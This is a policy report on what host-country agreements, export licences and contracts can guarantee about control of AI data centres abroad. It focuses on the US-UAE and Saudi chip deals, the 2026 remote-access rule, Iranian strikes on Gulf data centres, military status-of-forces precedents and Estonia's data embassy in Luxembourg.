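# What host-country agreements can guarantee about control of foreign-sited AI compute

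## What foreign-sited compute is and what an agreement can control

Foreign-sited compute means AI chips in a data centre outside the country that supplies them or whose companies run them. The host state is the country where the data centre is located. The home state is the country whose law governs the chip supplier, the operator or the AI developer, usually the United States. A host-country agreement is any instrument, binding or not, in which a host state sets terms for a foreign-controlled facility on its territory.

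Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Governments now negotiate over the rest. In November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the department's term for AI). The United States had announced plans in May 2025 for large sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

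### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the computing happens in graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers pack into tall cabinets called racks so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one common Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs on about half a square metre of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. The electricity comes from the grid, a power plant on the site or both, with diesel generators as backup.

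Satellite images show the chillers at a large site, so nobody needs an agreement to learn where it is. But Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the computers inside.

Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of capital spending on a current data centre, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The rest goes to construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators.

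### Why companies build abroad

Speed matters most to a data centre's returns. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data centre's value, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. They put the usual time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI sites, which few other governments can do.

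The paper calls its conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary. Its baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran, and in its scenario of a prolonged war the UAE falls from first place to sixth.

Power and politics at home also push companies to build abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes county-level moratoriums on new data centres in the United States and bills for statewide ones. Capital is another reason to build abroad, since several leading AI developers depend on private investors and Gulf states have used their sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure. Privacy and data-sovereignty laws also play a part, because many countries require companies to process some data within their borders.

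Closeness to users is a fairly weak reason to place compute in a particular country. By Epoch AI's estimate, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Brookings gives proximity more weight for inference (answering users' queries), and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to matter more as self-driving cars and industrial robots come to rely on remote models. Proximity hardly matters for training. A developer with spare capacity elsewhere can therefore move much of its work out of a host state far sooner than anyone could relocate the data center.

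### The layers of control

"Control" of such a site is really several kinds of control, and different parties usually hold them.

| Layer | What its holder can do | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Grant or withdraw permits, grid connection and power | Host state and its utilities |
| Building | Admit people or keep them out; sell or lease the premises | Local company, data-centre developer or cloud company |
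| Chips | Install, move, resell or replace the hardware | Cloud company or local owner, subject to home-state export rules |
| Operation | Run the machines, open and close accounts, keep records | Cloud company, often American |
| Use | Choose what the computers work on | AI developers, businesses and governments, often in other countries |
| Model weights | Copy, run, change or delete the model | AI developer |

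Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a state may hold some layers of AI technology and depend on foreign providers for others. A host state typically has strong control over the layers at the top of the table and weak control over those towards the bottom. It can cut the power, but as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, hosting does not automatically give it control over models that foreigners train there, and a model on local machines falls behind without updates from its developer.

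Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's documentation of its ownership data, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Location is an equally poor guide, because customers can reach many of these machines remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes.

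Some governments try to control more layers by buying "sovereign" packages from American companies. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, surveyed offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreigners. Governments can also bargain over who operates the data centres. Of the 300,000 chips in the Qatari deal, up to 100,000 are for the national company QAI and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

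### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often data centres have foreign operators. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. When it gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases, and they reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

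| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Their 48% share of investment is uncertain, mainly because of the table's last row, which covers investment with no identified operator. The 48% counts none of that investment as American-operated; if American companies operated all of it, their share would be 84%. Among investments with a known operator, their share is about 75%.

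Investment is also an imperfect proxy for computing capacity because prices for land, labour and bulk orders vary. It is probably more reliable for AI sites than for others, since most of their spending goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Searching for "sovereign" projects may have favoured those that governments advertise, and Chinese projects often go unreported. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

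Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with an outside estimate that 54% is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. This sum mixes a share of capacity with a share of investment, so it is only a rough guide. It also measures legal claims, which Richardson and colleagues distinguish from control. Whether a government can obtain data or restrict use depends on its enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

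### An invented site

A hypothetical 100-megawatt site has 35,000 processors. A host-state company owns it, a home-state operator runs it, and a home-state AI developer uses it.

The numbers are realistic. At 72 processors to a rack, the site needs about 486 racks, which draw 49 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment outside the servers, then another 40% at peak for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The total is 78 megawatts, and somewhat more in practice because the racks draw over 100 kilowatts. The invented site is much smaller than the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment alone by Epoch AI's count. Even so, Phillips-Robins and colleagues value an American site of the invented site's size at roughly $10 billion over its life and put its revenue at nearly $200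 million a month at full capacity.

### The instruments

Governments and companies can write their promises about such a site into several kinds of instrument:

- A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one.
- An executive agreement also binds the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote, on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers.
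- A non-binding memorandum records what governments intend to do. Breaking it may cost goodwill, but it gives nobody a claim in court.
- An export licence is the home state's permission to ship controlled goods. The home state can attach conditions to it, such as a security standard or a limit on users.
- A host statute is a law that the host state's own legislature passes, for instance to protect a site from search. A later legislature can repeal it.
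- A commercial contract sets duties between companies, or between a company and a government body. A court or arbitration tribunal with jurisdiction can award damages for a breach.

An agreement between governments does not by itself bind companies. At the invented site, neither the operator nor the developer is a party to the treaty, so one of the two states has to impose its obligations on them through a statute, a licence or a contract.

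Export rules are the instrument that the home state can change without the host country's consent, and the United States did so in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent out American chips. Its stated aim is to stop buyers from getting round export restrictions by remote access (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the terms. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing "significant" computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient qualifies as a company with American headquarters. BIS skipped the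 usual notice and comment period and gave companies with sales in progress 90 days to obtain the new licences, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

### What makes a promise hold

For oversight, a guarantee is a promise that holds even when one party wants to break it. Law can make it hold if a court or tribunal can rule against the party in breach and enforce the ruling. Physical control can make it hold without a court if the party that wants the promise kept controls the power switch, the doors or the passwords. Without either, the remaining deterrent is the prospect of losing revenue, investment or further supplies of chips.

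If the host state promised never to interrupt the electricity at the hypothetical site, it could still do so, because its own utility controls the supply. A tribunal might award compensation, but the processors would sit idle in the meantime. The remaining deterrent is cost, but much of the $200 million a month would fall on the foreign operator and developer. The host state itself would lose taxes, its local company's income and perhaps its next shipment of chips.

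An operator's promise to refuse certain customers is more reliable, because the operator answers to home-state courts, opens and closes the accounts itself, and would risk future export licences by cheating. The main weakness is that it may not be able to tell who its customers really are.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if a state depends on foreign AI technology and has no fallback computing capacity, whoever controls the underlying computers can disregard its rules, and is most likely to do so when the stakes are high. The paper therefore recommends that such states pool enough computing capacity to make their rules credible.

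Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over the United States once it depends on sites that are expensive to relocate. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. An investor has more bargaining power before it builds, and the host state has more once the money is spent. The shift is only partial for AI hardware, because owners replace chips and servers every three to six years and the home state can block the replacements.

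### How far military bases are a fair comparison

Military bases provide the longest record of one state running sensitive facilities on another's soil. Two kinds of document govern them. A basing agreement lets a state station forces or run facilities in another country, and a status-of-forces agreement settles which state's law applies to the visiting state's personnel.

The first likeness to foreign-sited compute is that a foreign party controls something valuable on land where another state is sovereign. Both can also come under attack. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and Iranian state media said that the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. No host state can promise that such a site will be safe from a third country. Local politics also affect both. Richardson and colleagues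 found reports of serious setbacks in 12% of the projects they studied, most often because of political or regulatory trouble in the host country or a shortage of money, power, staff or chips.

The comparison is weaker for hardware. A runway or harbour can serve for decades, while the servers in a data centre are old within a few years. Exactly how long they last is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A host state that seized the hypothetical site would hold equipment that was losing its value, and a thirty-year agreement would have to cover at least five generations of chips.

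A base also needs foreign troops on site, whereas an operator can run much of a data centre from its home country with local technicians. The law that protects foreign personnel therefore covers less of a data centre's operation than of a base's. Model weights also differ from runways and barracks because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Returning the building afterwards would not undo the theft.

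Finally, the parties differ. Governments both negotiate over bases and run them, whereas the owner, operator and developer at the invented site are all private companies. Any of them may want to sell, move or close for commercial reasons, even while both governments want the arrangement to continue.

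## The Gulf agreements of 2025 and 2026

Private companies own and run most AI data centres, but the American government has decided how many advanced chips reach the Gulf. It changed its terms for the United Arab Emirates repeatedly in about a year. Officials first licensed chips under security conditions, then dropped the licence requirement for chosen buyers, then reimposed one of the limits by other means. During the same period, Iran attacked data centres in the Emirates.

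### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments presented plans for a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, fifty times that of the hypothetical 100-megawatt site. The Emirati AI company G42 was to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

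The governments called their framework the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and gave its terms in outline. The UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips or computing to unauthorised users, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two countries would also tighten operators' checks on their customers. The campus's computing was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

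Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington gave more detail in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He described a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules for approved Emirati organisations. It would involve regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. He named no auditor and no penalty for failing an audit. The first project would be Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, the UAE would invest in digital infrastructure in the United States.

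*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compiles the chip figures from press reports. The UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating there. Observers expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs and American inspection rights. Reuters later reported that the UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

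Chavez found the arrangement still under negotiation in October 2025. The UAE had broadly promised to adopt security protocols compatible with American ones, but the two sides had not settled the detailed conditions or how to enforce them. The framework was therefore a weak guarantee. American officials could still withhold the chips, and they did so for several months.

### The November 2025 licences

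Rules from the Biden administration still required American approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each batch was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years.

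The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. The fullest account of these requirements, an article in Just Security, is second-hand. It says that the licences limited remote access from China, and cites reports that the department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. If those reports are right, officials were using the licences to obtain both security and money for American projects.

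The limit on remote access mattered because general export law had a gap. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence. Officials could close the gap for one buyer at a time by writing a limit into that buyer's export licence, but only if the buyer needed a licence.

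Deliveries were slow. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42, according to Just Security.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for G42 and several other buyers (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

American export rules sort countries into groups. BIS moved the UAE out of two groups with extra restrictions, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological items, and into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly close American allies. Exporters can send many military and dual-use goods to A:5 countries under standing permissions called licence exceptions, without applying for a licence for each shipment.

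The new group did not by itself free up AI chips, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE and then exempted a list of buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and Core42, an Emirati cloud company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

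Other buyers still need a licence, including government contractors and any Emirati state-owned corporations not on the list. A company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

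The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The Federal Register notice sets no ownership threshold for becoming an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

Officials attach security conditions to export licences, so they cannot impose conditions this way on buyers that the rule exempts from needing a licence. According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and the limits on Chinese remote access no longer apply. BIS kept one set of restrictions, in Part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for particular uses and users even when the buyer is on the list.

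#### The case for the rule

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as a partner. In the notice, it cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury (the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On security, it said that the UAE has a leading regional system of trade controls and that an American export control officer in the country works with local authorities against smuggling.

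Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also defended the decision, saying it would strengthen AI security and calling some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

The security argument is easiest to accept for the eight American companies, because they answer to American courts and have large businesses at home to lose. For the Emirati government and, until its ownership changes, G42, the argument depends much more on trust in the UAE's own controls.

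#### The case against it

Critics doubt those controls. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their restrictions. Earlier licences for G42 had caused disputes within the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. Officials now decide once whether to list a company instead of considering each licence application.

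Just Security adds that the American government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which may make it harder to protect model weights from theft. It reports no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The only specific return it identifies is the promise about G42's ownership. It says the administration probably wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a wartime supporter.

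Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a conflict of interest, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Neither point proves why BIS changed the rule, but both give a later Congress or president a reason to reopen it.

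The critics are right that the United States gave up its main means of imposing conditions on G42. Just Security's description of G42's access as "near-unfettered" is somewhat overstated, given the April 2027 expiry date and the Part 744 restrictions. Just Security also presents Chinese use of Emirati chips as a risk but cites no case of it.

The promised change of ownership could be valuable because it would bring the operator more firmly under American law, and that authority would not depend on future chip shipments. But the buildings and their electricity supply would stay in the UAE, and American investors could later sell their shares.

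### The limit on Chinese use returns

The November 2026 rule on remote access restored part of what the July rule had removed. It requires a licence for large-scale service to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and this requirement applies to data centres "wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS put the requirement in Part 744, whose restrictions the Emirati list does not override. G42 and the other listed buyers therefore need a licence to serve such customers on a large scale.

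The new control also covers chips already in place. If a data centre takes on such customers after delivery, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that company had no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster expl
ains. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which gives the UAE a reason to police its own operators.

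BIS dropped the limit in July and restored it in November. It said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it.

The limit on Chinese use applied to G42 as a licence condition for about eight months, lapsed for four months, and then returned as a general regulation. These changes did not require the UAE to break a promise or even to agree. A licence condition can bind the buyer, but it lasts only as long as the home state wants it, so it gives no protection if that state prefers investment or wartime help to oversight.

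The UAE's position is no more secure. Its access to chips depends on a regulation that BIS issued without advance notice or public comment and could amend in the same way. A reversal would affect the UAE gradually, since it would keep the chips it already had.

### A company contract, and the Saudi deals

An earlier arrangement in the UAE relied on a contract as well as a licence. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Because G42 had past ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei, Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which negotiated it with input from the US and UAE governments.

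The companies have not released the text. Chavez pieced together its main terms from public statements and press reports:

- Both companies must comply with American export law and raise their security standards.
- G42 must check its customers and exclude Chinese entities.
- A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter.
- A breach can lead to financial penalties and to arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

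G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, although Chavez says these steps were voluntary. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, and the approval came with its own limits on access and use.

The contract has an advantage over a licence condition because a new American regulation does not automatically cancel it, and Microsoft has a forum in which to bring a claim. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and the two companies can agree to change this one. If Microsoft decided that G42's business was worth more than strict compliance, the American government would need some other way to intervene. The duty to follow export law also becomes less strict whenever that law is relaxed, as it was in July 2026, though such changes do not affect the separate promise to exclude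 Chinese customers.

The contract appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres, so most of the planned campus falls outside it. In October 2025 Chavez compared it with three newer deals, including two in Saudi Arabia.

| Deal | Owner of the data centre | Operator of the AI systems | Disclosed security agreement between the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Yes, with penalties and arbitration |
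| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and others (expected) | None |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon for the cloud services, Humain for its language models | None |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain (expected) | Humain | None |

Stargate UAE was at least supported by the framework between the US and UAE governments. At the time of Chavez's comparison, the United States and Saudi Arabia had announced nothing similar, so oversight of the Saudi sites depended on ordinary export controls, Saudi regulation and the companies' compliance staff.

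The two Saudi deals also differ in who would run the computing services. Amazon planned to invest more than $5 billion with Humain in a site where Amazon would run the cloud services itself, so an American company would control the accounts and records, as at the invented site. Nvidia's deal began with 18,000 chips for a planned 500-megawatt cluster that Humain would run. Nvidia would supply the hardware and software but would not have an operator's control over customers, which leaves the export licence as the main American safeguard.

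Saudi Arabia did not join Country Group A:5 in July 2026, as Freifeld noted, so the United States still has a means of control over Humain that it gave up over G42. A Just Security article predicts that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will ask for the UAE's terms, and that Washington is unlikely to be able to favour one partner for long.

### Attacks on the data centres

The war with Iran showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to military attack, a risk that neither licences nor contracts address. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the structures and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

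In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

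A host state's promise to protect a site is useful against thieves, rioters or its own officials, but much less useful against another state. Iran is not a party to any agreement between the United States and the UAE, so no such agreement binds it. The host can supply guards and air defences, but it cannot promise that they will stop every missile. If it makes a reasonable effort and fails, it may not have breached the agreement, and the owner may have no claim against it for the damage.

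The host may also have little influence over the cause of the attack. After American and Israeli strikes, Iran retaliated by firing on Gulf states that host American forces. The UAE could have kept every promise about its data centres and still become a target because of decisions in Washington.

The home state could help defend the site. Gulf governments had hoped that AI deals would strengthen the American commitment to their security, according to Just Security. But American troops did not deter Iran from attacking Al Dhafra, so a promise to defend a data centre might not deter it either. Such a promise would also draw the United States further into the host's conflicts, which Brookings identifies as a risk of concentrating AI computing abroad.

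An agreement can still settle who bears the consequences and who pays for stronger buildings and insurance. It can also require the host to pass on warnings and to let a developer move its work out at short notice. The right to move would protect model weights better than chips, since a developer can keep copies of the weights in another country.

War also makes a site less valuable. A Just Security analysis modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5% of capital spending. Under those fairly mild assumptions, the returns on a data centre in the UAE fell below those in the United States. Delays also reduce the UAE's advantage in speed, which weakens its bargaining position.

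### The plan to disperse the campus

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE is revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt, which costs $30 billion, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. Officials are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The sources also described missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

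All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

Dispersal would make it harder to disable the whole project in one attack. Brookings cautions that hardening is expensive and may not work against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A data centre inside a mountain still needs electricity from outside or fuel for its generators.

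The new layout would also make physical checks harder. American officials who wanted to confirm that the chips were still in place would have to visit sites across the country, perhaps including some inside mountains. The limit on Chinese customers should still apply because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule counts computing across data centres that share work as if they were one system.

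## Whose law applies to the staff, the building and the data

The published terms of the Gulf deals do not settle whose courts may try a data centre's staff, whose police may enter the building, or who may order the operator to hand over data. The host state can do all of this unless it agrees otherwise, because its law applies to people and property on its territory. Military agreements have made exceptions for people since the 1950s. More recently, a few governments have made exceptions for buildings and data, mostly to host foreign government records or attract cloud customers.

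### How NATO members divide criminal cases

Many status-of-forces agreements follow the one that NATO members signed in London in 1951, which is reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces* (1955). Under Article VII, the home state's military authorities can try anyone subject to their military law on the host state's territory. The host state can try service members, the force's civilian employees and their families for offences committed there.

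If only one state's law makes an act a crime, that state has exclusive jurisdiction. If both states' laws do, the states have concurrent jurisdiction, and one of them has the primary right to prosecute.

| Offence | Jurisdiction | Who may prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| A crime only under home-state law | Exclusive | Home state |
| A crime only under host-state law | Exclusive | Host state |
| A crime under both laws, solely against the home state or its own personnel and their families | Concurrent | Home state first |
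| A crime under both laws, arising from official duty | Concurrent | Home state first |
| Any other crime under both laws | Concurrent | Host state first |

A state can waive its primary right. If the other state asks for a waiver and considers it particularly important, the state holding the right must give the request "sympathetic consideration" but does not have to grant it.

The official-duty rule causes the most trouble. The home state has the first right to prosecute a soldier who hits a pedestrian while driving a supply truck on orders, but the host state has it if the soldier was driving home from a bar. Article VII doesn't specify who decides whether a soldier was on duty. For civil damages claims, Article VIII gives that decision to an arbitrator chosen from the host state's current or former senior judges, and the arbitrator's decision is final.

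This gap mattered in Japan in 1957, when William Girard, an American soldier guarding a machine gun at a firing range, used a grenade launcher to fire an empty cartridge case and killed Naka Sakai, a Japanese woman collecting scrap metal. Japan and the United States had already adopted rules modelled on NATO's. Girard's commander certified that he had been on duty, but Japanese officials replied that firing at scavengers was not part of guarding a gun. After talks in a joint committee, the American government let Japan try him. Girard sued to stop the handover and lost in the US Supreme Court, which held in *Wilson v. Girard* that a state has exclusive jurisdiction over crimes within its borders unless it agrees to give up that jurisdiction. A Japanese court gave him a three-year suspended sentence.

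The agreement alone did not produce that result, because each government had a reasonable argument about what "duty" meant. The United States gave way, probably because it valued its relations with Japan more than winning the argument.

### Custody and immunity

The right to try a suspect is separate from the right to hold one. Under the NATO agreement, a suspect already in the home state's custody stays there until the host state brings charges. The 1998 US-Philippines Visiting Forces Agreement lets the United States keep custody until all judicial proceedings end.

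In December 2006 a Philippine court convicted Daniel Smith, a US marine, of rape and sent him to a local jail. American officials argued that the proceedings would last until the end of his appeal, and they called off a joint military exercise. Before the month was out, Philippine officials had moved him to the US embassy in Manila. In February 2009 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled in *Nicolas v. Romulo* that Philippine authorities, not American ones, had to detain him, but it let him stay at the embassy while the two governments negotiated over a suitable place. An appeals court acquitted him that April, and he left the country without returning to a Philippine jail.

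The United States and Iraq could not agree on immunity for American troops. A 2008 agreement required the troops to leave by the end of 2011. Both governments considered keeping some of them on as trainers, but the Obama administration wanted the Iraqi parliament to approve immunity from Iraqi courts. In October 2011 Iraqi political leaders said they would accept trainers but not immunity, and the troops left in December. Even a host that wants foreigners to stay may find it politically impossible to exempt them from its courts. The American government could withdraw its soldiers in response, but a data centre would be harder to withdraw.

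### Why data centre staff have no immunity

An American engineer at a data centre in the Gulf has none of these protections. The NATO agreement applies only among its members. Even in a member state, its "civilian component" covers only civilians who accompany a force and work for one of its armed services, according to the text published by the UK Foreign Office, so a private company's employees do not qualify. Local technicians would not qualify either, because the definition excludes the host state's nationals and residents. Diplomatic immunity does not apply because it belongs to people who work for an embassy.

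Two governments could sign a treaty that gave data centre staff the same status as a force's civilian employees, but this might protect the staff less than it appears to. For example, a host-state judge might order a technician to reveal a password, and the technician might refuse on the employer's instructions. Disobeying a foreign judge is not normally a crime in the United States, so the host state would have exclusive jurisdiction. The official-duty rule would not apply, because it decides which state has priority only when both can prosecute.

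Broader immunity for staff could leave nobody able to prosecute their serious crimes. In 1960 the US Supreme Court barred the military from court-martialling its civilian employees abroad in peacetime. Congress partly filled the gap in 2000 by letting ordinary federal courts try serious crimes by civilians who work for or accompany American forces overseas. Commercial data centre staff fall into neither group, so the home state would need a new criminal statute before it could credibly ask a host for immunity.

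Iraq also shows why a host might refuse to exempt foreign contractors from its law. After the 2003 invasion, the occupation authorities exempted them from Iraqi legal process for acts under their contracts. In 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in a Baghdad square. The agreement that Iraq and the United States signed the next year gave Iraq the primary right to try American contractors.

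Companies can protect their systems without immunity for local staff by limiting what those staff can do. If technicians can replace chips and cables, but only people in the home state hold the encryption keys, the host state cannot unlock the model weights by arresting a technician. A technician under pressure could still help someone tamper with the machines.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

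Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg takes almost the opposite approach, protecting the building and its contents but not the people who work there. In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, according to Nighat's *Data embassies* (2026). The government later decided to keep critical data abroad, and in 2017 it agreed to rent space in a Luxembourg data centre. This became known as the first data embassy, meaning servers that hold a state's data abroad under that state's legal control. It holds Estonia's land, population and business registers, among other records, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*.

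Legally it is not an embassy. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), the parliamentary file on the treaty, explains that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to the site. The two governments therefore had to write each protection into Estonia and Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*. Its main terms are:

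- Access (Article 2): Luxembourg provides the premises in working order and must admit Estonia's authorised representative.
- Inviolability (Article 3): Luxembourg may not search, requisition or seize the premises. Its officials, soldiers and police may not enter without Estonia's approval.
- Emergencies (also Article 3): Officials may presume that Estonia approves if there is a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety.
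- Protection (Article 4): Luxembourg must guard the premises against intrusion and damage as well as it guards its own.
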